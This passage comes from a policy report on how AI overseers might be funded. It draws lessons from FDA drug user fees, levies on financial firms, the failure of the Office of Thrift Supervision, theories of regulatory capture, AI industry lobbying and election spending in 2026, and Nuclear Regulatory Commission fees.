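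These trends don't show that the fees lowered the standard. Companies now develop more drugs for rare diseases and for cancers with particular mutations, where large trials are hard to run, and patients with no other treatment often want earlier access. When the FDA departs from the advice of its committees of outside experts, it is usually to be more cautious, according to *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research. This also counts against the idea that the agency favours the companies that pay its fees.

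The case against the fees is stronger for monitoring drugs after approval. A drug trial may involve a few thousand people, so some dangers appear only when millions take the drug. For its first ten years, the act barred the FDA from spending fees on safety work after approval. Congress allowed some of this spending in 2002 and removed most of the remaining limits in 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx turned out to raise the risk of heart attacks. While the restrictions were in place, the part of the agency that approved drugs grew much faster than the part that monitored them afterwards.

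The FDA's performance goals still leave out most of this work. The agency acknowledges in its report to Congress that they don't cover the continuing monitoring of drugs on sale. Managers therefore have a published score for how often they approve or reject drugs on time, but not for how quickly they notice that a drug is hurting people.

### Industry money, deadlines and the expiry date

The fees, the deadlines and the expiry date could each do harm on its own, though critics often blame industry money for all of it.

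Industry money gives the FDA little direct reason to approve any particular drug. A company pays the application fee when it applies and doesn't get it back if the FDA rejects the drug. The program fee begins only after approval, but the FDA sets its rates to reach a fixed total, so an extra drug on the market mainly lowers the bill for everyone else. The studies of last-minute approvals can't show that the money is to blame either, since the companies on both sides of the comparison were paying under the same system. The fees matter more because they make the FDA dependent on the companies. An agency that gets three quarters of its review budget from companies can't easily walk away from talks with them.

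Deadlines have the strongest evidence against them, and they don't require fees. A 1962 law gave the FDA 180 days to decide, but it routinely took longer because it lacked staff and faced no penalty for being late. The 1992 act added money and a reason to comply. A tax-funded agency with enough reviewers and a strict deadline would be just as tempted to finish reviews on the last day. Longer limits, pauses, and extensions like the one in the new agreement all help.

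The fee law's expiry date gives other people leverage over the FDA. Without a renewal, the agency would have to stop collecting fees, and its usable reserve at the end of fiscal 2025 would have covered about eleven weeks. It must normally give staff 60 days' notice before laying them off, so it would have to start preparing layoffs well before the law lapsed. In 2022 President Biden signed the renewal on the last possible day. The FDA then had to plead with companies to pay quickly, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects 'Majority' Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea*.

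Congress can't let the programme lapse, so members attach other changes to the renewal. The 1997 renewal law made it easier to approve a drug on one main trial with supporting evidence. The 2012 law created the "breakthrough" designation for promising drugs, which more than one in five new drugs have used since. But the 2007 law, passed after the Vioxx scandal, gave the FDA power to order safety studies and label changes for drugs already on sale. Renewals have favoured whichever group had the most influence at the time, including consumer advocates. BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants 'America First' on the table* (2025) predicted that the White House and Congress would be tempted to use the next renewal as a bargaining chip, and the discount for American trials is an early example.

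### What would carry over to AI

The drug fee system depends on the FDA's power to keep a product off the market. Drug companies agreed to pay in 1992 because each month of waiting for approval used up part of a patent. Developers in the United States, Britain and the EU need no licence to release a general-purpose AI model, so a fee couldn't buy them a faster decision. Most would presumably fight a licence requirement before they argued about the fee.

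If a legislature did require a licence, the sums would be manageable. An overseer with the $110 million budget estimated earlier would need 24 applications a year at the FDA's current fee to fund itself from application fees alone. If it split its revenue between application and annual fees as the FDA does, it would need only about five applications, and owners of licensed models would pay the other $88 million in annual fees.

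Deciding what counts as an application would be harder for AI models than for drugs. A drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades, and the FDA doesn't charge an application fee when a company seeks approval to change a drug already on sale. Developers update AI models constantly. If the fee were $4.6 million for a new model and nothing for an update, companies would classify releases as updates whenever they could. The FDA has had a milder version of this problem with companies that win approval to treat a rare disease, which carries no application fee, and then add a common disease to the same drug's approval. The proposed agreement would charge half the application fee for the first such addition.

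Deadlines would also be more dangerous in AI regulation than in drug regulation. Frontier developers replace their best models within months, so a twelve-month review could end after the model was already out of date. A legislature would probably allow weeks, and nearly every decision would then fall close to the deadline. FDA reviewers receive years of trial results in a standard format, but AI evaluators have to run many of their own tests, and they would face the most pressure to stop just after finding something odd.

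The early American ban on spending fees to monitor drugs after approval would be a particularly bad rule for AI regulators to copy. Much of what they need to learn only becomes visible after a model's release, when users connect it to new tools and find uses its developer never tested. A rule that keeps taxpayers contributing makes more sense, provided it sets their contribution as a share of the regulator's spending. A minimum that rises only with inflation, like the FDA's, would soon be trivial for a regulator whose computing costs can quadruple in a few months.

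The program fee would be the easiest part to adapt because the FDA charges it on products already for sale, without requiring a new application. In that respect it resembles the levies that financial regulators charge the firms they supervise. But the FDA collected 2,781 program fees in 2025, so no single product mattered much to its budget. An AI regulator might have ten companies to bill, and losing one could cut its income by a tenth or more.

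## Financial regulators paid by the firms they supervise

Banks, brokers and listed companies pay their regulators every year, whether or not they apply for anything. This makes financial levies a closer model than drug fees for overseeing AI developers. Levies are common. *Who pays for banking supervision?*, which covers 90 supervisors, found that financial authorities are more likely to charge banks a levy, while central banks are more likely to use public money.

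### How Australia turns a budget into bills

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates companies, markets and financial services. The Australian government sets its budget, and ASIC then recovers the cost from the firms it regulates. After each financial year ends in June, it works out what each firm owes.

1. Staff record their hours on timesheets, and ASIC uses these to assign pay and suppliers' bills to 52 subsectors, such as credit rating agencies or insurers.
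2. It spreads shared costs, such as offices and computers, over the subsectors, mostly in proportion to the costs it has already assigned.
3. It subtracts whatever a subsector overpaid the year before, or adds whatever it underpaid.
4. It divides each subsector's total among the firms in it, either equally or according to how much business each one does.

ASIC charges listed companies according to their market value. Regulating them cost A$57.0 million in 2024-25, split among 2,014 companies (ASIC, 2025). Each paid A$4,000 plus A$29.01 for every A$1 million of market value above A$5 million, so a company worth A$1 billion owed about A$32,900. Companies worth more than A$20 billion paid the maximum charge of A$584,052. Even the largest company in Australia therefore supplied less than 0.2 percent of ASIC's levy income through this charge, so losing any one of them would have little effect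 on that income.

Firms will pay for ASIC's 2025-26 costs in April 2027, up to 21 months after ASIC spent the money. The government has to cover the gap, so even a regulator that firms pay for in full can depend on the treasury for cash.

ASIC publishes estimates in advance, but they can be wrong. Accounting Times reported that regulating auditors of listed companies and similar entities cost ASIC A$9.8 million in 2024-25, 40 percent more than the A$7 million it had predicted, because it stepped up surveillance and enforcement. Flat charges can jump too, and firms that give only general financial advice will pay about A$10,979 each for 2025-26, up from A$4,854, according to SMS Magazine's *ASIC advisory levies rise materially* (2026). To soften such jumps, ASIC shares out the cost of a special enforcement fund using each subsector's three-year average.

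Frontier developers could afford much larger unexpected bills than financial advisers can. If ten of them split the $20 million cost of a lawsuit against one, each, including the company being sued, would pay $2 million. The other nine would have good reason to complain about paying for a rival's misconduct.

ASIC's *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement* also explains that ASIC charges the cost of pursuing unlicensed operators to licensed firms in the closest subsector, on the grounds that they benefit from a clean market. It does the same with new kinds of business that don't yet have a subsector. An AI regulator would need a similar rule to cover the cost of finding developers who should have registered and didn't.

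ASIC estimates its recoverable costs for 2025-26 at A$400.5 million, up 19 percent from A$337.6 million the year before. It attributes the increase to extra funding for supervision and enforcement and to the timing of its spending. Ministers could approve the increase at little cost to taxpayers, which is an advantage when tax revenue is short. They also kept the power to cut ASIC's funding, and ASIC expects its recoverable costs to fall to A$382.7 million in 2027-28.

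### Who sets the total in Britain and the United States

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, has more control over its income than ASIC does. Each spring it proposes a total and invites comments, and then its board approves the fee rules. Parliament doesn't vote on the amount. For 2026/27, FCA (2026) puts the total at £788.9 million, 0.7 percent more than the year before.

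The FCA groups firms by the kind of business it permits them to do, gives each group a share of the total, and divides that share by a measure of the group's activity. For firms that deal with their own money, the measure is the number of traders. That group has a share of £70.5 million and 8,242 traders, so a firm pays roughly £8,550 for each trader before any rebate.

The FCA funds the rebates from fines. It can keep enough of the fines it collects to cover that year's enforcement costs, and must hand the rest to the Treasury. It uses the money it keeps to reduce the next year's fees for every firm except those it fined. This reduced total fees for 2026/27 by £72.4 million and portfolio managers' fees by 28.8 percent. Because the money lowers fees instead of raising the budget, the FCA gains nothing by fining firms more, and firms that weren't fined pay less towards the cost of enforcement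 against their competitors.

Only nine organisations commented on this year's fee proposals. Their comments changed how the FCA divided the bill but not its size. The FCA dropped a charge to insurance distributors for a project on financial advice after one trade body questioned it. It refused another trade body's request to delay a rise in minimum fees and use its reserves instead.

The Financial Conduct Authority sometimes charges the cost of a project to the firms involved, which would suit AI better than its general fee formula. In 2025/26 it collected £6.9 million from 44 motor lenders for its work on commission in car finance, an average of about £157,000 each. But it spread part of the cost of its cryptoasset work over firms such as mortgage brokers and insurance distributors.

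At the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US supervisor of national banks, the Comptroller sets both the fees and the spending. About 94 percent of the agency's income comes from fees that banks pay twice a year, based mainly on their assets, according to the OCC's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*. The agency's costs in fiscal 2025 were $7.14 for every $100,000 of assets it supervised, or about $714,000 for a bank with $10 billion in assets. Small banks pay a higher rate per dollar of assets than large ones.

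The OCC charges weak banks more. American examiners rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure), and the OCC adds 50 percent to the fee of a bank rated 3 and 100 percent to the fee of a bank rated 4 or 5. The surcharge reflects the cost of supervision, since weak banks take more of examiners' time. It also means that the OCC earns more when it gives a bank a poor rating, provided the bank stays under its supervision.

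The SEC, the US stock market regulator, sets its fee on share sales each year to raise the amount Congress has appropriated, which was $2.149 billion for fiscal 2026. The SEC's *Order Making Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Adjustments to Transaction Fee Rates* (2026) set the fee at $20.60 per million dollars, or about 21 cents on a $10,000 sale, based on expected sales of $104.1 trillion between April 4 and the end of August.

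The fee that exchanges pay the SEC was zero for almost eleven months from May 2025. The SEC expected to have collected its whole appropriation for the year by then, so it had to stop charging (SEC 2025). It could not start again until 60 days after Congress passed the next appropriation, which happened in February 2026. The pause did not affect how much the SEC could spend.

| Regulator | Who sets the total | What a firm's bill depends on | When firms pay |
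|---|---|---|---|
| ASIC | The Australian government | What its subsector cost, and often its share of the subsector's business | Up to ten months after the year ends |
| FCA | Its own board, after consultation | The business it has permission to do, and how much of it | During the year, some firms in two instalments |
| OCC | The Comptroller | Its assets, and its rating if that is poor | Every March and September |
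| SEC | Congress | The value of shares sold, which the exchanges report | As sales take place, at a rate reset each year |

### The Office of Thrift Supervision

ASIC and the FCA have no domestic rival that a firm could switch to. American banks can choose their regulator, because it depends on their charter, the licence they operate under. The OCC supervises banks with a national charter, while a state-chartered bank answers to its state supervisor and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. New York's state supervisor, the Department of Financial Services, also hosts the state's AI office. Even very large banks switch charters. JPMorgan Chase and its predecessor moved their main bank from a national to a state charter and back between 1996 and 2010.

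Until 2011, lenders that mainly financed homes could also choose a thrift charter and be supervised by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a Treasury bureau that Congress created in 1989 after hundreds of such lenders had failed. Thrifts funded the OTS through fees based mostly on their size, so it lost income when one merged with a bank or changed its charter.

The largest thrift supervised by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was Washington Mutual, which had $300 billion in assets and supplied 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue from 2003 to 2008, according to a Senate investigation. John Reich, who ran the OTS, called the bank's chief executive his largest constituent in an email.

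Over about five years, OTS examiners recorded hundreds of serious problems at Washington Mutual, including careless mortgage lending and weak controls, but their superiors relied on the bank's promises to fix them and took no formal action until 2008. The bank kept a rating of 2, which means "fundamentally sound", until February of that year. The FDIC, whose insurance fund would have had to pay for a failure, pressed for a lower rating. The OTS resisted, then cut the rating to 4 on September 18, a week before the bank failed.

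Washington Mutual's collapse was the largest bank failure in American history. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) cites a congressional investigation that blamed it largely on late corrective action by regulators who were at odds with each other. The paper adds that the failure would have used up the entire deposit insurance fund if JPMorgan Chase hadn't agreed to take over the bank's assets.

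Countrywide, the biggest mortgage lender in the United States, used this choice in March 2007, as the housing market was weakening. Its bank switched from a national charter under the OCC to a thrift charter under the OTS. Countrywide executives later told The Washington Post that the OTS had presented itself as a less antagonistic regulator than the OCC. Within a year, Countrywide was in so much trouble that it agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. The OTS also supervised the whole AIG insurance group, because AIG owned a small savings bank. AIG needed a government rescue in September 2008.

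Fees probably weren't the only reason for the OTS's leniency. Its leaders openly wanted less regulation, and in 2003 its director posed for photographers holding a chainsaw over a stack of banking rules. The OCC also took its income from banks, and some of its large banks failed or needed help. But the OTS was in a particularly weak position because it oversaw a shrinking kind of business, one firm paid more than a tenth of its costs, and every firm it supervised could switch to another regulator.

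Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. In July 2011 most of its thrifts moved to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which is also funded by fees. Banks therefore had one fewer regulator to choose from, but the firms being supervised still paid their regulator. The act also stops most banks under a serious enforcement order from escaping it by changing charter.

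Regulators still compete for banks. The OCC's *Calendar Year 2027 Fees and Assessments Structure* cuts the agency's main rates by 25 percent, partly because its surplus had grown too large and partly to "encourage new entrants to the federal banking system". The agency had already cut them in September 2025, by 30 percent on a bank's first $40 billion of assets and 22 percent on the rest (OCC, 2025). These cuts show that the OCC uses lower fees to attract banks, though that isn't the same as supervising them leniently.

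The OTS is a warning about letting AI developers choose their regulator. They might be able to choose if a state office and a federal body both offered a route to compliance, or if a country charged only the companies based there. They would have much less choice under a law that applied to every model on sale in a country, because avoiding it would mean giving up their customers there. But if only ten developers paid the regulator, each would supply a tenth of its income on average, not much less than Washington Mutual's share of the OTS's income.

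### When two examiners rate the same bank

Cases like Washington Mutual can't easily show whether some regulators are more lenient, because banks that expect trouble may seek out a particular regulator. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks. A 1994 law spared state-chartered banks two examinations in the same year, so state and federal examiners began to take turns, every 12 months or every 18 months for smaller banks. The schedule doesn't depend on how healthy the bank is, so if one set of examiners keeps giving lower ratings, the difference must come from the examiners.

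The study covered ratings from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly undid this by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest for management quality, where examiners use the most judgement. While federal examiners were in charge, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits. The researchers take this as a sign that federal examiners made banks deal with problems that state examiners had let pass.

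Stricter ratings aren't always more accurate, so the study also compared later outcomes. States whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures, and a larger share of their banks couldn't repay the aid they received in the financial crisis. When these banks failed, the FDIC sold their assets at bigger discounts. Banks that had received much more favorable ratings from state examiners than from federal ones were also more likely to get into severe trouble. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the rotation, because lenient states may differ from strict ones in other ways.

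Of the explanations the researchers tested, local unemployment best accounted for state examiners' leniency, which suggests that they hesitated to be strict with banks that lent to struggling local businesses. State supervisors with less money and fewer trained staff were also more lenient. The study found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient in the hope of being hired by the banks.

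The results are consistent with the suspicion that fees encourage leniency, but they don't prove it. State supervisors generally depend on fees from the banks they charter, and they lose that income if a bank switches to a national charter. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve don't charge state banks for these examinations, and the FDIC pays depositors when a bank fails. But state and federal examiners also differ in their training, pay and ties to the local economy, and the rotation can't separate the effect of fees from these other differences.

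The study also provides limited evidence about very large firms. Banks rotate only if their last rating was 1 or 2, and Federal Reserve members only if they have less than $10 billion in assets. The average member bank in the sample had $160 million in assets at the start. Banks also seem to have tidied their books a little before federal examinations, so the real gap between examiners was probably larger than the measured gap.

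The finding about resources is the most useful one for AI oversight. An understaffed examiner was more lenient even though there were no bribes or threats. The same could happen at an AI regulator that can't afford to check a developer's claims.

### Whether banks that pay more get easier treatment

*Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) studies how the fees banks pay affect their supervision. Large banks pay more than small ones but also differ from them in many other ways, so the paper uses the size-based rules in fee schedules to separate the effect of the fee from that of the bank's size. It finds that regulators were more lenient with banks that paid higher fees, and that these banks borrowed more and took more risk.

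This study comes closest to directly testing whether levies make regulators more lenient, but it should be read with some caution. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*, a later journal article, cites it only as a working paper dated 2017. The study compares banks that all paid fees, so it can't show that a tax-funded regulator would have been tougher on them. High fees may also matter most where banks can switch regulators and take their fees with them, as American banks can.

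If the effect is real, how a levy is calculated matters as well as whether there is one. A regulator that charges in proportion to revenue would depend most on the largest developer, which is probably also the one whose models most need careful testing. A cap like the one ASIC sets for listed companies would reduce that dependence, but ASIC's cap works because some 2,000 other companies share the rest of the bill. With only ten developers paying, a cap would shift the cost to the smaller ones. A legislature could instead have the government collect the levy and pay the regulator a fixed budget, so that losing a developer would reduce the treasury's revenue but not the regulator's. The SEC's fees already work much like this.

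### Whether levies protected staff

Supporters of levies reply that a supervisor may be somewhat influenced by the firms that fund it, but that levy funding lets it keep its staff when governments cut public spending. They consider keeping inspectors more important than making them fully independent.

British experience after 2010 supports this. While the government was cutting its funding for workplace inspectors by 35 percent over four years, the Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, raised its total levies for 2011/12 by about 10 percent to £500.5 million. Firms paid the levies, so the state of the public finances was no obstacle. The comparison is imperfect because the banking crisis had just convinced politicians that financial supervision was too weak, and they had not concluded the same about factory inspections.

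Recent budgets give weaker support. ASIC's costs are rising, but the FCA has kept its budgeted headcount flat for 2026/27 and called this year's increase in its total budget the smallest in a decade. Its budget for everyday work is rising by 1 percent, less than inflation. No minister had to impose these limits, because the FCA itself presents low fees as part of supporting growth.

The United States provides the strongest evidence against the reply. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency held a surplus of $1.77 billion in September 2025, enough to run the agency for almost a year and a half. It still expected its full-time staff to fall 24 percent, from 3,618 in fiscal 2024 to 2,767 in 2026, and planned to lose 715 of them between 2025 and 2026. Keeping those 715 would have cost about $190 million a year, which the surplus could have covered for nine years.

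Better bank health doesn't explain the OCC's cuts, since the share of its banks rated 1 or 2 fell from 96 percent in 2021 to 93 percent in 2025. The agency lists reducing regulatory burden as its first priority and has dropped some fixed requirements for examining small banks, so it may need fewer examiners for the lighter supervision it now intends. The savings went to the banks, which will save about $270 million a year from the 25 percent cut in rates if their assets stay the same.

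About 18 percent of SEC employees left in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *Recent Workforce Reductions and Other Personnel Management Changes* (2026). Most took a payment to leave, and the SEC told GAO that it had dismissed nobody against their will. Its appropriation had not fallen. In testimony to Congress, SEC chairman Paul Atkins (2025) asked for the same $2.149 billion as in the two previous years while planning for 447 fewer full-time staff. The administration has proposed $2.08 billion for fiscal 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026).

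Taxpayers fund the derivatives regulator, the CFTC, which also had a large staff reduction in 2025, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Proposed Federal Budget for Fiscal 2027 Would Cut Staff, Funds for SEC*. It is now asking Congress for $410 million, 12 percent more than in 2026, and for 14 more staff. It also wants to start charging user fees, though the chairman of the Senate Agriculture Committee will probably be hard to persuade, according to Roll Call's *CFTC bucks trend, seeks more money from Congress and proposes fees* (2026). In 2026 the tax-funded CFTC was trying to grow while the levy-funded OCC shrank, so levy funding clearly didn't determine which agencies lost staff.

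These American cuts came from an administration that wanted smaller agencies, and the OCC had plenty of money when it made them. They are weak evidence of what a levy would do if tax revenue from work declined. Britain after 2010 is closer to that case, and the levy worked there. But the president appoints the Comptroller, and an appointee can still return levy money to the firms that paid it. A rule that reserves part of the income for hiring, like the one drug companies won in the proposed FDA agreement, would have protected the OCC's examiners better than its surplus did.

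## Whether fees or taxes make a regulator easier to capture

The OCC, which is funded by industry levies, lost examiners, and the tax-funded CFTC lost staff too. But even a fully staffed regulator can act in the interests of the companies it oversees. Economists and political scientists have three main explanations for this, and none of them starts with who funds the agency.

### Three accounts of capture

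The economist George Stigler described capture as a trade in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). An industry wants things that only government can give it, such as subsidies and limits on new competitors. Politicians want votes, campaign money and jobs for their supporters, which an industry can supply. Each company has enough at stake to organise, while each member of the public loses too little to notice. Stigler concluded that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and benefit most from it. Because the trade is with elected politicians, it works just as well when taxes pay for the regulator.

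*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models a legislature that pays an agency to supervise a firm. The firm knows something the legislature doesn't, such as how cheaply it can operate, and earns an extra profit *R* as long as the legislature stays ignorant. The agency sometimes finds the evidence, which it can hide but can't fake. The firm will spend up to *R* to keep officials quiet, but favours such as future jobs cost the firm more than they are worth to the officials. If each dollar of benefit to an official costs the firm 1 + *λ* dollars, officials can gain at most *R* / (1 + *λ*) from silence. To keep officials honest, the legislature has to reward them at least that much for reporting the evidence.

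Suppose a bad test result would cost an AI developer $100 million in delayed sales, and the developer must spend two dollars on favours to give an official one dollar of benefit. *λ* is then 1, and the official could gain up to $50 million by burying the result. Few officials take bribes, so this sum overstates the danger, but no civil service could match it with bonuses. In the model, the legislature can instead shrink *R*, so that the firm has less to gain from concealment. A law requiring AI developers to publish their own test results might do this.

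*R* is the same whether taxes or fees pay the agency's salaries. The size of the budget still matters, because an agency that can't afford to look for evidence won't find any, and the firm then has no need to influence it.

Daniel Carpenter, who led the studies of drug deadlines, and the historian David Moss thought that people diagnose capture too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which they edited, they define capture as industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. In their view, anyone who alleges capture has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it, and show that industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it. They distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still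 does some good. They add that companies often want fewer rules, whereas the companies Stigler described wanted rules that kept competitors out.

Most of the evidence against fees does not meet this standard. The drug-deadline studies found harm, but no sign that companies had sought rushed approvals of unsafe drugs. Countrywide's switch to a milder bank regulator comes closer, because the company acted deliberately.

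### How companies can use fees

Fees give a company leverage over its regulator only if the company can credibly threaten to move to another one, as American banks could by changing their charters. The threat isn't credible if leaving means giving up the business.

Companies can bargain over renewal when a regulator's power to charge them expires, as the FDA's does every five years.

Fees can also pull a regulator's work towards what the payers want. This happens when the law limits what fee money may buy, or when the payers help to choose the regulator's targets. An AI overseer that billed developers by the hour for tests they had requested could easily pay for those tests but would struggle to pay for an investigation that nobody had requested. A general levy that the overseer could spend on any of its duties would mostly avoid this.

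Depending on one large company is dangerous when its money goes straight into the regulator's budget and nobody else would replace it. If the legislature fixes the budget and the regulator divides the cost among the companies that remain, those companies make up the difference when the large one leaves. That gives them a reason to ask the legislature for a smaller regulator.

Every fee system gives companies a reason to want a cheaper regulator, but for frontier developers that reason is weak. If ten of them split the cost of a $110 million overseer, each would pay $11 million, or about 0.02 percent of sales for a company that sells $50 billion a year. The largest fine the EU AI Office can seek from such a company is more than a hundred times that amount. The company would therefore care far more about the overseer's decisions than about the fee, and it would care about those decisions just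 as much if taxpayers paid.

### How companies can use a tax-funded budget

When taxes pay for a regulator, a company that wants to change the regulator's budget has to persuade the people who set it. In the United States these are mainly the members of Congress who write spending bills. Persuading them is easiest when the sum is small and few voters are watching, as with the $10 million for CAISSI inside NIST's $1.85 billion. In Britain a company would need to persuade only one department. Officials can also redirect a regulator without changing its budget, as the White House seems to have done with CAISSI.

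AI companies have plenty of money for lobbying. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (Project On Government Oversight, 2026). At that rate, the three would spend $30 million a year, three times the maximum CAISI could receive in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, more than any other Big Tech company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

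Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six technology companies early in the year, more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet and Meta employed 174 of them. Lobbying firms earned a record of almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

These totals cover everything the companies want from Washington, including government contracts, data centres and chip exports. Federal disclosures don't show how much of the money the companies spent arguing about a regulator's budget. In the one clear example, OpenAI asked for a larger budget for CAISI.

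Election spending is larger still. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million of AI money on 68 congressional races in the 2026 midterms. That would fund CAISSI at its 2026 ceiling for almost eight years.

Most of the money came from two networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First has large backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Stigler's theory treats an industry as a single bloc, but the AI industry is split on regulation.

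The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state law on frontier developers that also set up New York's AI office. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in a Democratic primary for Congress, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on this race.

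The spending led to few victories in the general election. Leading the Future's groups spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Most of the Republicans whom either network supported lost, and Democrats took control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, argues that the crypto industry's leverage depends on frightening lawmakers, who now have less reason to be afraid. The same is probably true of AI companies.

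Donors can still gain influence when they lose close races. White describes giving modest sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, to buy or reward their loyalty. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, and legislators in safe seats often stay long enough to lead the committees that set budgets. Even voters who punish a candidate for supporting data centres are unlikely to follow a vote on one line of a spending bill.

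In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked 17 experts how the AI industry might capture American policy. The experts worried mostly that regulation would be missing, weak or too heavily weighted towards some goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems politicians discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, including lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academics. None of these channels depends on who pays the regulator. The study recorded what experts believed before the 2026 spending and didn't measure how well any channel works. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the interviews are evidence about industry's methods but don't establish that policy moved against the public interest.

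*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) treats governments as accomplices of the AI industry and describes the industry's influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, depends on few payers. By law it must recover nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, except for certain activities that taxpayers fund. In fiscal 2026 it plans to collect $818.8 million of its $971.5 million budget, or 84 percent, in fees, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The annual fee for each of the 95 operating power reactors is $5.55 million, or $527.6 million in all. Their operators also pay smaller fees for storing spent fuel and hourly charges for inspections and licensing work.

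Constellation, the largest operator, runs about 20 reactors, and its annual fees supply roughly a seventh of the NRC's fee income. Washington Mutual supplied about the same share of the thrift regulator's income, but Constellation has much less leverage. It can't switch to another regulator, and it would hardly close a profitable plant to avoid a bill of under $6 million.

Reactors do close for other reasons, and the remaining reactors then share the cost. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NRC Open to Dialogue on Fee Collection* described growing concern in the industry that the remaining plants would have to cover the lost fees. Congress responded with a law that limits a reactor's annual fee, as far as practicable, to its 2015 level plus inflation, which is now $6.54 million. If the total cost stayed the same, the fee would exceed that limit once 15 of the 95 reactors had closed.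 The NRC would then have to cut its spending or find the money elsewhere.

If ten AI developers paid equal shares and one left, the others' bills would rise by 11 percent, about as much as the remaining reactors' bills would rise if nine or ten reactors closed. A cap like the one for reactors would start to limit fees after one or two departures.

In some groups of NRC licensees, very few still pay annual fees. Only one private uranium-recovery company does, and its fee rose from $27,700 to $50,300 in a year. State regulators now oversee most such companies. Among research reactors and similar facilities, only two of 29 operating licensees pay annual fees, and the rest are exempt. In both groups, the NRC has moved some of the cost to taxpayers to keep the fees fair and stable. When very few licensees pay, an agency can't easily recover all its costs through fees.

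A regulator can also lose fee payers when a state takes over licensing. Connecticut began licensing its own users of radioactive materials at the end of fiscal 2025, which took about 100 licensees away from the NRC. Partly because of that loss, the NRC then raised annual fees for every category of user that remained. An industrial radiographer's fee rose from $31,700 to $34,300.

Fees haven't protected the NRC from losing staff. Its budget rose by 3 percent in fiscal 2026, but the number of staff working directly on regulation fell by about 121, or 7 percent, mainly through the Trump administration's deferred resignation scheme and other voluntary departures. The agency spread its overheads over fewer working hours, so the hourly rate it charges companies rose from $318 to $337.

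Licensees also monitor how the regulator spends their fees. In a letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Nuclear Energy Institute (2024) objected that about $6 million of the year's budget would subsidise rent for the FDA and the National Institutes of Health. This scrutiny can catch waste that taxpayers would not notice, but the industry can also use it to keep arguing for a smaller budget.

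The most important recent change to the fees came from an executive order that Donald Trump signed in May 2025, which called for fixed deadlines on licensing decisions and caps on fees to enforce them. Since October 1, 2026, the NRC has had to set a maximum charge for each review that ends in a final safety evaluation. If a review costs more and the applicant isn't at fault, the agency must finish it without billing the applicant or any other licensee for the excess. The agency says that it doesn't expect to exceed the caps, and that the caps will push staff to find serious safety issues early.

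Some commenters feared that reviewers would avoid work likely to exceed the caps and that applicants would respond slowly. Two of the critics want more nuclear power, which makes their objections harder to dismiss. The Breakthrough Institute's *NRC Fee Reform Should Improve Performance, Not Impose Rigid Caps* warned that badly designed fees can distort an agency's incentives. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) disputed that the caps would make reviews more efficient and pointed to legal limits on the agency's power to waive fees. The caps are too new to have produced evidence, and the NRC has yet to set the 12- and 18-month deadlines the order calls for. The record of drug deadlines suggests that the NRC's deadlines may do more harm than the caps.

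An older case shows that a regulator can be lenient even when its income isn't at risk. In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio for inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until the following February. Workers soon found that acid had eaten a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick. The agency's inspector general concluded that officials had delayed largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The owner owed the same annual fee either way, so the fee doesn't explain the delay.

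### Comparisons across many agencies

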